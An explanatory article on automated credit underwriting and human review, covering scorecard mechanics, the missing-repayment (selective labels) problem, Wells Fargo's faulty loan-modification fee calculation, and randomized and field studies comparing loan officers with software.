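# Over-reliance on automated decisions in lending, and what human review can correct

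## How automated lending works and why errors can stay hidden

Automated lending uses statistical and machine-learning models to decide who gets credit, how much and on what terms, including the price. Lenders call this decision underwriting. For most of the history of banking, a loan officer made it after reading the applicant's papers and often meeting the applicant. Credit bureaus then began collecting records of borrowing and repayment from many lenders, and a formula using their data could replace much of the officer's reading. In automated underwriting, software makes the decision without a person judging the case.

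A lending model treats identical files the same way. This removes the whims of individual loan officers, but also means that a fault in the model affects every applicant whose file triggers it. Critics of heavy reliance on these models argue that such faults can do serious harm before anyone notices. Defenders reply that human lenders make more and worse mistakes.

### One application, step by step

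In this example, which uses invented figures, an applicant asks to borrow $5,000 over three years. The lender's software checks her identity, screens for fraud and requests her credit bureau file, which lists her current debts, credit limits and past arrears. It adds what she entered on the form, such as her income and the purpose of the loan. All of this is hard information, meaning facts recorded as numbers or categories.

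A model then turns the file into an estimate of how likely she is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. The traditional tool is a scorecard, which typically uses 10 to 20 characteristics. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Lenders estimate the weights from past borrowers whose repayment outcomes they know. If her total is −3, her estimated risk of default is 4.7%. If the bureau file also contains one missed payment that adds 1 to the total, the risk rises to 11.9%. Newer models combine the characteristics in more complicated ways. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that most credit-scoring models at 13 European banks use decision trees, which split applicants into ever smaller groups by a series of questions.

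The lender then compares the borrower's estimated risk of default, p, with a cut-off. Suppose it earns $400 on a loan like this if she repays and loses $3,600 if she defaults. Lending is profitable on average if (1 − p) × 400 is larger than p × 3,600, which is true for any risk below 10%. She therefore gets the loan if her estimated risk is 4.7%, but not if it is 11.9%. Many lenders also sort approved borrowers into bands and charge the riskier ones higher interest rates, so a wrong entry in the bureau file can raise her rate even if she still gets the loan.

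Many lenders refer applicants near the cut-off to a person. They might approve everyone below 8%, refuse everyone above 13% and refer the rest. Our applicant, at 11.9%, would be referred, and the reviewer might learn that she missed the payment because a standing order failed when she changed banks. This is soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to codify, and the application form has no field for it.

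### Who makes the decision

Lenders can make credit decisions in three ways: a loan officer decides alone, a model decides alone, or a model recommends and a person decides. In the third arrangement, the person can depart from the model's recommendation, which is called an override. One lender often uses several arrangements at once, with software handling small loans and people handling large ones. Here, "reviewer" means any person who can check and change a model's credit decision.

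The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these distinctions. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the models supported human decisions except on small retail loans, which the summary describes as "sometimes" automated in one place and "often" automated in another. Some banks counted a human as in the loop when an employee merely explained the decision to a customer who asked, even though the model had made that decision without human review.

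Official surveys mostly count firms that use AI, so they don't show how many loans are decided without human judgment. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech by an ECB supervisor, said that more than 85% of large European banks use AI in some form. Far fewer use it for credit scoring. The ten workshop banks made up about 67% of the large banks that reported AI credit scoring in live use, which implies about 15 such banks out of the roughly 110 that report to the ECB. Yet Signorini (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in finance*, a speech from the Bank of Italy, said that about three-quarters of the larger Italian banks use AI and big data to assess creditworthiness.

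The two counts probably differ because they cover different things. Singh and colleagues note that it is not yet clear whether logistic regression, the method behind the scorecard above, is AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank with an old scorecard and a strict cut-off could therefore automate every small loan it makes and report no AI, while a bank that uses AI only to summarise contracts would still count as a user.

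Surveys beyond the euro area have the same limitation. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that 81% of 352 financial firms surveyed worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026 were adopting AI at some level, and that about two-thirds were not monitoring it for bias or arbitrary discrimination. In Britain, 86% of the 196 firms that answered a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority use AI. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that fewer than 10% use or plan to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes. But firms can automate refusals without agents, for example with a scorecard. The safest reading is that full automation is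 common for small consumer loans and that a person usually still reviews larger ones. Even this rests mainly on 13 banks' descriptions of their own practices, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few.

### The argument against heavy dependence

Two kinds of mistake matter in lending. A wrongful denial is the refusal of an applicant who qualified or would have repaid. A wrongful approval is a loan to an applicant who then defaults. The lender loses money on wrongful approvals and so has a strong reason to look for them, while the harm from a wrongful denial falls mostly on the applicant. The argument against relying heavily on models combines five claims, each of which can be true or false separately.

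Critics say that a fault in an automated system repeats across every case. A program that misreads a field does so every day until somebody repairs it, whereas a tired loan officer may misread a single file. A documented fault that affected many customers over a long period would support the claim, and the best-known candidate is a faulty calculation at the US bank Wells Fargo that led to customers losing their homes. But repetition also makes repair easier, because once a lender has found the fault it can rerun every affected file, which it can't do with an officer's occasional mistakes. Evidence that lenders usually find such faults early, or that scattered human errors add up to more wrongful denials, would count against the claim.

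Refused applicants also leave no repayment record, so a lender cannot see its wrongful denials in its own results. Finding out how much this matters requires lending to people whom the model would refuse. If they default about as often as the model predicted, the missing records are harmless.

Errors can also stay hidden because human reviewers may rely too much on the model. Over-reliance means following an automated decision when available evidence shows that it is wrong, and critics expect it to grow as staff get used to a model that is usually right. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the model doesn't show over-reliance or rule it out, since a careful reviewer would also agree with a good model nearly always. A better test is to mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers catch. The same experiment can also reveal the opposite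 problem, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a model's advice when following it would give better results.

The claim that expertise disappears takes longer to test. Officers who no longer judge ordinary applications may lose the feel for unusual ones, and new staff may never acquire it. Evidence for the claim would be a lender that had to bring people back after years of automation and found that they judged worse than before. The claim would be wrong if staff kept their skills by judging referred cases alone, and the loss would not matter if their judgment had never added anything to the model's. Either way, lenders seem poorly prepared, because few of the banks in the ECB workshops had explicit fallback procedures in case their AI failed.

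Finally, applicants may be unable to tell what went wrong. An applicant who knows only that her score was too low cannot dispute a specific error, such as a missed payment recorded by mistake. The World Bank lists consumers being unaware of the algorithm, or powerless over it, among the risks of algorithmic scoring. About 75% of consumers fear that AI could bring bias or unfair treatment in financial services, and only 8% think current laws protect them adequately, according to a report by the US organisation Consumer Reports that the law firm Ballard Spahr summarises. These figures measure distrust, which is poor evidence of error. Better evidence would come from following refused applicants to see how many receive a correct and specific reason, and how many of those then get a mistake corrected. Loan officers' explanations should be tested in the same way, since officers can also give vague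 or untrue reasons.

### The case for the models

Loan officers also have failings. Two officers can reach opposite decisions on the same file, and so can one officer on two different days. Some favour applicants who resemble them. Many work under sales pressure, and an officer who earns a commission on each loan gains from approving people who will default after the commission is paid. Economists call this mismatch between the employee's interests and the lender's an agency conflict, and it does not arise when a model makes the decision.

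There is also evidence that models judge risk better. The World Bank states that algorithmic scoring predicts default better than traditional methods, partly because it uses more information, such as real-time transactions. Signorini reports evidence that AI can improve access to credit for businesses with short credit histories. In a randomized comparison of car loans, automated underwriting earned the lender more than human underwriting did.

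None of this refutes the critics' claims. According to the World Bank, lenders once openly used gender and marital status to judge creditworthiness, and women ended up with thinner financial histories. A model trained on those histories reproduces the gap even when it isn't given an applicant's gender. Higher profit is also weak evidence about wrongful denials, because the profit comes from people who got loans. But critics still have to show that a person, alone or with a model, would refuse fewer good applicants than the model does, with similar losses from defaults.

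### The missing repayment record

That comparison is difficult because a lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Evaluating a decision rule only on the cases it accepted therefore gives a systematically biased answer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a study of automated trading that reviews the credit literature, attributes the formal statement of the problem to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017.

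A lender can lack repayment data for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) compiles 390,644 applications from 2012 using the public files of LendingClub, a US online lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of the loans (16%) defaulted. The other 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, have no repayment to observe. Nearly half of all applicants, 180,903 people, had a credit score below 660, and none of them got a loan.

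Lenders also lack repayment data on applicants refused by loan officers, but this gap is less regular. Because officers disagree, some applicants with weak files are approved by a lenient officer, and whether they repay gives the lender a clue about similar applicants whom a stricter officer refused. A single model with a single cut-off removes this chance variation, so the lender loses that clue.

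A small invented example shows how a fault can stay hidden. A model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the 700 (5%) default. Then a fault, perhaps a misread income field, causes the software to refuse 100 of those 700. These 100 are of average risk, so 5 would have defaulted and 95 would have repaid.

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 600 |
| Defaults among the approved | 35 | 30 |
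| Default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Refused | 300 | 400 |
| Refused because of the fault, though they would have repaid | 0 | 95 |

The default rate stays at 5% because the fault removes borrowers and defaults in the same proportion. If it had instead removed 100 riskier applicants with a default rate of 10%, 25 of the remaining 600 borrowers would default. The rate would fall to 4.2%, and the lender might mistake the fault for an improvement.

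The fault lowers the approval rate from 70% to 60%, and an attentive manager would ask why. But a weaker pool of applicants would cause the same drop, and if the fault has been there since the model's first day, there is no earlier rate to compare. At $400 earned per repaid loan and $3,600 lost per default, the 100 borrowers rejected because of the fault would have earned the lender $20,000, a loss that doesn't appear in its accounts.

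Researchers have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes reject inference as a family of techniques that assign outcomes to these applicants so that a model can learn from them as well. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a test on synthetic data, where every applicant's outcome is known, one such method recovered between 22% and 36% of the performance that a model loses by learning from accepted applicants alone. Correction is harder with real data. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of them default. It concludes that the data do not identify what an earlier statistical correction was meant to correct. It also found two errors in the original preparation of the data, one of them in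 the coding of age. The errors did not change the conclusions, but they had gone unnoticed in an analysis published in 2013.

Agreement between a model and past refusals is even weaker evidence. *AI-BAAM* (2025) applies a scorecard built on data from approved small businesses in Malaysia to 264 applicants the lender had rejected. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, which the paper presents as a sign that the refusals were not arbitrary. That may be right, but without repayment records for the 264 applicants, the result shows only that the scorecard agrees with the earlier decisions. They would also agree if both made the same mistake.

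A lender can find hidden errors more reliably by auditing refused applications at random. A reviewer judges each sampled application afresh, ideally without seeing the model's decision. If a fault caused 100 of 400 refusals, a random sample of 20 would include five of them on average and would miss all of them only about three times in 1,000. The reviewer must work from original documents such as payslips, because a screen may display the same misread income that the model used. Even the original documents won't reveal the fault if it is a badly estimated weight in the model rather than a wrong fact about the applicant.

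Only repayment can settle that, so a lender can make test loans. It approves a random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, perhaps for small sums, and sees whether they repay. Suppose the 300 people whom the working model refused would default at a rate of 20%. If the lender makes 40 test loans across all 400 refusals, it should expect 6 or 7 defaults, compared with 8 if there were no fault. Chance could easily produce that difference. The fault is much easier to detect if the lender sorts refusals by their stated reason. If all 100 faulty refusals carry the reason "insufficient income", the lender should expect two or three defaults from 50 test loans within that group, instead of ten.

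A lender loses about $400 on average on each full-sized test loan to an applicant whom the model was right to refuse. Smaller loans cost less, but a person who repays $500 may not repay $5,000. Borrowers who default also damage their credit records. A lender can finish an audit in days, but may have to wait three years to learn whether a borrower repays a three-year loan, and the fault keeps causing refusals in the meantime.

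## Wells Fargo's faulty loan-modification calculation, 2011 to 2018

For at least seven years, Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, used software to judge whether homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for a loan modification, a change to the terms of an existing loan that lowers the monthly payment. The software's formula was faulty and caused wrongful denials. For many of these homeowners, the alternative to a modification was foreclosure, in which the lender takes the home and sells it to recover the debt.

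### How a fee could turn approval into refusal

The US Treasury started the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) in 2009, after the financial crisis. The program paid mortgage servicers, the companies that collect borrowers' payments, $1,000 for each permanent modification and required them to follow its rules, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022). According to training materials from the Vermont Bar Association (2021), the servicer aimed for a payment of 31% of the household's gross income by adding the missed payments to the balance, cutting the interest rate, extending the loan to as long as 40 years and postponing repayment of part of the principal. The servicer also ran a net present value test, which compares what the loan's owner can expect to receive with and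 without a modification.

Foreclosure proceedings generate attorneys' fees, which the bank's software included in its calculation. HAMP limited how much of these fees a servicer could count. Gibbs Law Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2020), filed for homeowners who sued the bank, says the software added the limit to the fees instead of capping the fees at the limit. If a lawyer had charged $1,500 and the limit was $2,000, the software would have used $3,500 instead of $1,500. The overstatement always equals the larger of the fee and the limit, here $2,000. If this description is correct, the fee was wrong in every file that went through the faulty step.

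Most of those errors probably changed nothing, because an extra $2,000 matters only to a borrower who barely qualifies. The regulators' orders do not specify which step of the calculation the extra fees affected, but an invented example shows how they could matter. A couple earns $4,000 a month before tax, so their target payment is $1,240. They owe $408,000, including arrears and the correct fees, and the best terms available are 2% interest over 40 years. Ignoring postponed principal, their payment would be about $1,236, so they would qualify. Another $2,000 in fees would raise the payment to about $1,242, which is above the target, so they would be turned down.

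Wells Fargo's calculation used a formula rather than machine learning. The program's rules determined the right answer for each file, so anyone with the file and the rules could have checked it. Nobody can check an estimated risk of default that way. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often machine-learning models go wrong, but it shows that a large bank can miss an error in simple arithmetic.

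### Noticed in 2013, fixed in 2018

The main official account is the *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, that Wells Fargo accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, the formula errors lasted from at least 2011 until April 2018. The bank noticed the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not hurt borrowers' chances of getting a modification. It still tried to correct the fee calculation, and the homeowners' lawyers date a partial fix to 2015. In March 2018 the bank found that the correction had failed and that it was still not offering modifications to some borrowers who qualified.

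The fault went unnoticed for about three years, then lasted more than four years after the bank knew about it. The first three years fit the critics' claim that a software fault repeats across many cases before anyone sees it. The later delay was a failure of the people responsible for the software. The order does not explain how they decided in 2013 that the error was harmless. If they checked only a few files, they could easily have picked borrowers for whom the extra fee made no difference.

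In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered Wells Fargo to fix its handling of foreclosures. In 2015 it found that the bank had not done so and stopped it from expanding its mortgage servicing. The OCC also found a separate software error in the calculation of escrow, the money a servicer collects for property tax and insurance. That error affected 76,720 accounts and led to about 184 wrongful denials between March 2013 and October 2014. In May 2016 the OCC fined the bank $70 million, partly over the escrow errors, and lifted the restrictions (OCC, 2016).

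The fee error continued for almost two more years. In Gibbs Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019), the homeowners alleged that the bank had kept quiet about the error to avoid a heavier penalty. They settled before trial, so no court ruled on the allegation.

### How the count grew

Wells Fargo disclosed the error in August 2018. The bank said it had wrongly denied or failed to offer modifications to about 625 customers and had completed foreclosures in about 400 of those cases, Fox Business reported in *Wells Fargo*. It set aside $8 million for these customers. It also said it had fixed the error in late 2015, but according to the CFPB, it had learned in March 2018 that the fix had failed. In November 2018, the bank raised the figures to 870 denials and about 545 foreclosures and moved the error's end date to April 2018, according to Reints (2018) in *A Wells Fargo Error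 Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures*.

| Date | What the figure covers | Number | Of these, foreclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Customers refused or not offered a modification, 2010 to 2015 | 625 | about 400 |
| November 2018 | The same, 2010 to 2018, including related errors | 870 | about 545 |
| October 2020 | Members of a class action limited to borrowers who lost their homes | 505 | 505 |
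| Soon afterwards | More borrowers who met the same definition | 741 | 741 |
| December 2022 | Accounts with incorrect "loss-mitigation outcomes" | about 3,200 | not stated |

The first and last rows measure different things, because the August 2018 figure counts customers from one internal review and the CFPB's figure counts accounts over a longer period. Loss mitigation is the industry's term for all the ways of avoiding foreclosure, so the 3,200 may include mistakes other than a refused modification. The 3,200 figure is also not a count of households that lost their homes.

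The class action offers a better comparison because the class definition stayed the same. The first settlement, which the court approved in October 2020, covered 505 people. Shortly afterwards, the bank identified another 741 it had missed. Two years after announcing the error, it had therefore found only about 40% of the foreclosed borrowers it would eventually identify. In principle, a lender can repair a software fault by rerunning every affected file, but Wells Fargo took years to establish which files those were.

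Compensation also came late. Alicia Hernandez, the lawsuit's named plaintiff, lost her New Jersey condominium in 2015. Three years later, the bank sent her a letter about the miscalculation and a cheque for about $15,000. The second settlement paid each borrower at least $14,000 for economic losses. According to the CFPB's order, total remediation for the fee error was about $77.2 million, or roughly $24,000 per account.

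Nobody knows how many of these people would have kept their homes if the formula had been right, because there is no record of how they would have repaid a modified loan. A foreclosure can also make the refusal look correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals "Calculation Error" That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports that when the bank disclosed the error, it said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. This claim had some merit, since some borrowers would have fallen behind again on easier terms. But they qualified for those terms, and the CFPB classed some of the foreclosures as wrongful.

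The order does not give the number of modification requests that the software handled correctly, so its counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, even for Wells Fargo. An industry-wide rate would require similar reviews at other lenders, including ones that regulators had no reason to investigate.

### Two more failures, one with employees in the process

According to the same order, Wells Fargo wrongly identified about 190 borrowers as dead between July 2013 and September 2018, so it never assessed them for modifications that it offered without an application. These borrowers had no refusal to dispute, but a phone call to each would probably have exposed the mistake. The order does not specify whether software or an employee made it. The bank is paying the borrowers about $2.4 million.

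The other failure involved deposit accounts rather than loans, but it is directly relevant to human review. From at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated fraud-detection system flagged suspicious accounts for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts. Customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks. The freezes affected more than one million customers, and the bank is paying them over $160 million.

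The CFPB's press release attributed the freezes to a "faulty automated filter" and did not mention the employees. But according to the order, employees reviewed flagged accounts before the bank froze them, so having a person in the process did not prevent the harm. It is less clear why, because the order doesn't record how many flagged accounts employees cleared or what evidence they could see. The case therefore does not establish over-reliance. Much of the harm came from freezing everything, which would have left a customer without unrelated money, such as wages, even when an employee had correctly spotted a fraudulent deposit. The bank later began placing holds on individual deposits where that was enough to prevent further fraud.

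Employees may also lack the information they need to help. Between November 2012 and at least August 2018, some customers with car loans asked Wells Fargo to put a payment towards the principal. Branch employees could not warn them that they also had past-due amounts, because the bank had not given branches that information. As a result, the bank applied payments less favourably than it could have on nearly 210,000 accounts.

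### Which check would have caught the fee error

Testing the software on cases with known answers would have been the surest check, and probably the cheapest. If the homeowners' description is right, a single test with a fee of $1,500 and a limit of $2,000 would have exposed the original fault, because the program would have used $3,500. The related error that lasted until 2018 might have needed a different test. According to the homeowners' complaint, the government also offered servicers a free program for calculating eligibility. Wells Fargo could have run both programs on the same files and investigated every difference in the results, without having to guess where a fault might be.

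Recalculating a sample of files by hand would also have worked, if the reviewer had started from the lawyers' invoices and the program's rules. The reviewer would have needed to compare the fee as well as the final decision, because the fee could be wrong even in a file where the borrower got a modification. Even a small sample might therefore have revealed the fault. Missing records can make this check impossible. SIGTARP, the federal watchdog for the crisis-era rescue programs, found that servicers in its sample had made mistakes entering homeowners' information in the net present value test and had not kept enough documentation of what they entered.

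An audit that checks only whether denials were correct is much less likely to detect the fee error, and Wells Fargo passed one while the error was still occurring. After a 2012 settlement over foreclosure abuses, an independent monitor had outside accountants test the bank's files. The National Mortgage Settlement monitor's *Compliance Scorecard* (2014) reports about 6,850 hours of work over six months on 20 measures. The bank passed the measure for "incorrect modification denial" and failed only one, which concerned deadlines for collecting documents. The scorecard does not indicate whether the accountants recalculated attorneys' fees.

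The allowed error rate for incorrect denials was 5%, and the National Mortgage Settlement monitor (2015) treated a result as a potential violation only if it exceeded that threshold. Suppose a fault accounts for 1% of a bank's denials, and auditors who can recognise every wrongful denial examine 100 of them. They have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but only about one chance in 2,000 of finding the six needed to fail the bank. A 5% tolerance is reasonable for scattered clerical errors but makes less sense for software, because one wrong answer can indicate a fault that produces thousands more.

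Audits can find other kinds of error more easily. SIGTARP's *Homeowners Wrongfully Terminated Out of HAMP* reports that the Treasury examined 100 files per large servicer each quarter and found that six of the seven largest had wrongly removed homeowners from the program. The servicers had removed them for supposedly missing too many payments, which an auditor can check against the payment history. An auditor has less reason to question a fee that looks plausible.

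Complaints were the weakest of the four checks. In its 2022 order, the CFPB credits them with helping to detect some of the violations, without specifying which. A homeowner could complain about a refusal but could hardly know that the software had inflated a fee. Debora Granja, one of the plaintiffs, alleged that bank representatives first told her she would easily qualify, and that others told her around 2012 that she did not. That contradiction should have prompted someone to recalculate her file. But refusals were common. Servicers turned down about 70% of HAMP applicants, nearly 4 million homeowners, according to HousingWire's *SIGTARP report reveals massive failure of HAMP*. A few hundred complaints arising from one bank's formula would have been hard to pick out unless staff investigated the cause of each refusal.

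By late 2013 the bank already knew that the fee was wrong, so it should have recalculated every past refusal with the right fee and counted how many decisions changed. After the attempted fix, it should have tested the program again.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2021) later required the bank to test its loan-modification tools after every change, have their decisions checked independently and look for the root causes of complaints. The OCC found that errors in these tools had harmed borrowers and that weak controls had delayed the discovery of those errors. It also told the bank to pay particular attention to manual processes when evaluating the tools. A second OCC *Consent Order* (2021), issued the same day, imposed a $250 million penalty, partly for breaches of an earlier order on compliance and customer compensation. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings. The CFPB's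 order ended in January 2025 (Wells Fargo, 2025), and the OCC ended its order on loan modifications that March.

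## A randomized comparison of human and automated underwriting in car loans

Starting in 2013, a large US car lender randomly assigned each loan application to either software or a loan officer. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the loan officers' loans. The Wells Fargo case has no such comparison, so it does not show how many mistakes loan officers would have made on the same files.

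### How the lender divided the applications

Many Americans borrow for a car through the dealer who sells it. The dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. The dealer then picks the bid that earns it the most among those the buyer will accept. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), an early draft of the study, reports that the lender studied typically faced three to ten rival bids. Its borrowers were subprime, meaning they had weak credit records. They paid about 19% interest a year, and nearly a quarter defaulted.

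The lender's officers followed a guideline that sorted applicants into tiers by credit score, income and other risk factors. Everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The software instead put the risk factors into a regression equation, which made it closer to a traditional scorecard than to newer machine-learning models. Because the officers and the software used different methods, the experiment can't show how well the officers would have done if they had seen the equation's estimate. Field studies such as *The Value of Man in AI Man* can address that question.

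In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships in 40 states, which led to about 140,000 loans. Each application at first had a 50% chance of going to the software, but the lender raised that chance towards the end as its managers grew more confident. Dealers and buyers did not know about the experiment.

Randomly assigning about a million applications to each group should make the two groups nearly identical on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so any sizeable difference in results must come from the underwriting. If managers had instead chosen which applications to automate, they might have picked the easy ones, and the software's loans would have done well even if it judged risk poorly.

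However, the two groups of borrowers differed. About 93% of applications produced no loan, because the lender refused them or another lender won the auction. The software's lower default rate could come from choosing safer borrowers, from setting terms that suited them better, or both.

Indarte (2021), a Wharton finance scholar who discussed the study at a conference, wanted more evidence that the assignment was random. The best check would compare all applicants in each group, including those the lender refused, but the researchers lacked that information. Officers and software made roughly equal numbers of loans, which is consistent with an even split of applicants but doesn't prove it.

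### More profit, fewer defaults and higher interest

Jansen and colleagues calculate profit as what the lender receives on a loan, including money from selling a repossessed car, minus what it paid for the loan. They discount later payments because money received later is worth less. On average, the officers' loans earned 26.4% of the money invested, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower for the software's loans, at roughly 21.9% compared with 23.5%.

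The data end in July 2019, when about 41% of the loans were still running. For these, Jansen and colleagues projected future payments and defaults using more than 15 years of earlier loans. The result doesn't seem to depend on the projections, because the profit gap was 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 loans old enough for their full term to have ended. According to the 2020 draft, default rates under human and automated underwriting were similar for the first 18 months and differed only later, so a lender that stopped such a test after a year would have missed the difference.

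Borrowers paid for part of the extra profit, because the software's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. On a near-average loan of $17,800 over 69 months, that adds about $4.50 to a monthly payment of roughly $425, or $310 over the full term. An extra profit of 2.7% on the same loan is about $480. Even if every borrower repaid in full and on schedule, higher interest would explain only about two-thirds of the gain. Fewer defaults probably explain much of the rest.

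For every 1,000 borrowers, 16 fewer defaulted under automation. That could be a large benefit to those 16, since a borrower who defaults can lose the car and still owe money. But some of them may be people whom the officers approved and the software would have refused, and the experiment does not show whether they would have been better off without the loan.

### Risky loans just below a threshold

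Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations for the officers' weaker results, one of which is agency conflict. According to Indarte, officers earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The quarterly pay gave them a reason to avoid bad loans, but they also gained from winning more auctions.

The lender's rule on loan-to-value ratios illustrates the conflict. The ratio compares the loan with the value of the car, so a $12,500 loan on a $10,000 car has a ratio of 125%. Above 125%, the lender required a higher interest rate and a special exception for high-risk borrowers. The higher rate made it harder to win the auction, so an officer who wanted the commission had a reason to favour risky borrowers with ratios just below 125%, where the rules still allowed a bid with a lower rate.

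The officers' loans did cluster just below 125%. Officers charged less interest than the software on loans with ratios between 124% and 126%, by about 0.17 percentage points above 125% and 0.44 points below it. Just below 125%, the officers' loans were 9.2 percentage points more likely than the software's to default within three years. For other loans with ratios between 122.5% and 127.5%, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

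Dealers did not know whether an officer or the software would judge an application, so even if they knew about the rule and adjusted loans to fit under it, the software should have received just as many adjusted loans as the officers did. Jansen and colleagues also checked the officers' loans near the limit for inflated car values and found no sign of them.

The borrowers whom officers favoured just below the line had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. However, across the experiment, borrowers with a past bankruptcy were 6.3 percentage points less likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers, perhaps because bankruptcy had cleared their other debts.

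All these loans could comply with the lender's rule, so an audit that checked only compliance would have passed them. The rule itself was part of the problem, because officers would have had little reason to favour loans just below 125% if the required interest rate had risen gradually with the loan-to-value ratio.

The threshold can explain only a small part of the overall profit gap, because about 13% of loans had ratios between 122.5% and 127.5%, and fewer still were just below the threshold. Agency conflict may also have affected other loans, where it is harder to see. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) reports a separate experiment in which a large bank switched some small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The change increased the number of loans by 31%, their size by 15% and the likelihood of default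 by 28%. The car lender might therefore have gained some of the software's advantage by paying its officers differently, but it did not test this.

### Why the gap widened for riskier borrowers

The other explanation is that people struggle to weigh many facts at once, which would hurt them most on difficult files. Compared with the software, the car lender's officers did worst on borrowers with low credit scores and high debts. Supporters of human review often expect the opposite, because an experienced officer can ask questions and consider circumstances that a formula ignores. The table, based on figures from Jansen and colleagues, shows the software's profit advantage in percentage points, with borrowers divided into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income.

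| | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium debt | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low debt | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The software was still 2.64 points ahead of the officers among borrowers with high scores and low debts. Jansen and colleagues are therefore a little generous to the officers when they describe the two as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans.

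The researchers defined a loan's complexity as how hard its outcome was to predict, so a risky loan was not necessarily a complex one. Using about 112,000 loans from 1997 to 2012, they compared a model's prediction of each borrower's risk of default with what happened. If the predicted risk was 30%, for example, the error was 0.3 for a borrower who repaid and 0.7 for one who defaulted. They then identified the characteristics that went with large errors, such as a low credit score, a large loan or an old car, and used them to estimate the complexity of each loan in the experiment.

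This measure overlaps heavily with risk. If a model's estimates are accurate, the expected error for a borrower with default risk p is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at a risk of 10%, 0.42 at 30% and 0.50 at 50%, so riskier borrowers usually count as more complex. The researchers adjusted for predicted risk in their 2021 slides and found that the software's advantage still grew with complexity, while risk by itself made no clear difference. This supports their explanation, but two measures so closely related are hard to separate.

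Indarte raised a different objection, that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, the wider gap would be more evidence of agency conflict. Indarte proposed checking whether officers clustered more heavily below the 125% line when a loan was complex, and whether they beat the software at maximizing their own pay. If they did, they would have been good at judging loans but aiming at something other than the lender's profit. Officers may instead have given up some profit to avoid risk, but Indarte noted that their higher default rate makes this unlikely.

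The officers did have one source of soft information, the dealers, who sometimes told them things that helped a buyer get credit. But dealers want to sell cars, so what they pass on is likely to favour approval.

### How officers at a Chinese lender used the same data

Evidence from a lender with a different pay system helps separate the two explanations. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese company that lent to small businesses from 2011 to 2015. Its officers did not look for customers, and their bonuses depended on the revenue from the loans they approved, so they had less reason than the car lender's officers to approve bad loans. Liu cautions, however, that the officers' exact aims are uncertain.

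All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided whom to approve and how much to lend. They had 70 recorded facts about each applicant, along with photographs of the business, and could phone the borrower. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random. In the 2020 version of the study, Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then tested it on the others. For each month, Liu kept the loan sizes the officers had chosen but reassigned the larger loans to the borrowers with higher predicted repayment.

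The estimated profit rose from 15.6% to 21.5%, a relative gain of 38%. When Liu used an ordinary linear regression instead, profit fell to 13.5%, below what the officers achieved. The US car lender's software also used a regression and beat its officers, so whether a simple model does better than people may depend on the lender.

The model and the officers used the recorded facts differently. Liu split categories such as industry into separate yes-or-no variables, for a total of 205, and found that 147 helped to explain the model's predictions. Individual officers used only 25 to 56. They also mostly added factors up one by one, while the model could account for combinations, such as education mattering more in one industry than another.

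Officers also overreacted to alarming figures. Liu found that borrowers with at least one accounting figure among the worst 5% made up 28.1% of those who defaulted and 15.8% of those who repaid, so such figures did help predict default. But officers gave these borrowers smaller loans than the model's ranking justified. More experienced officers were no less biased and, if anything, more so.

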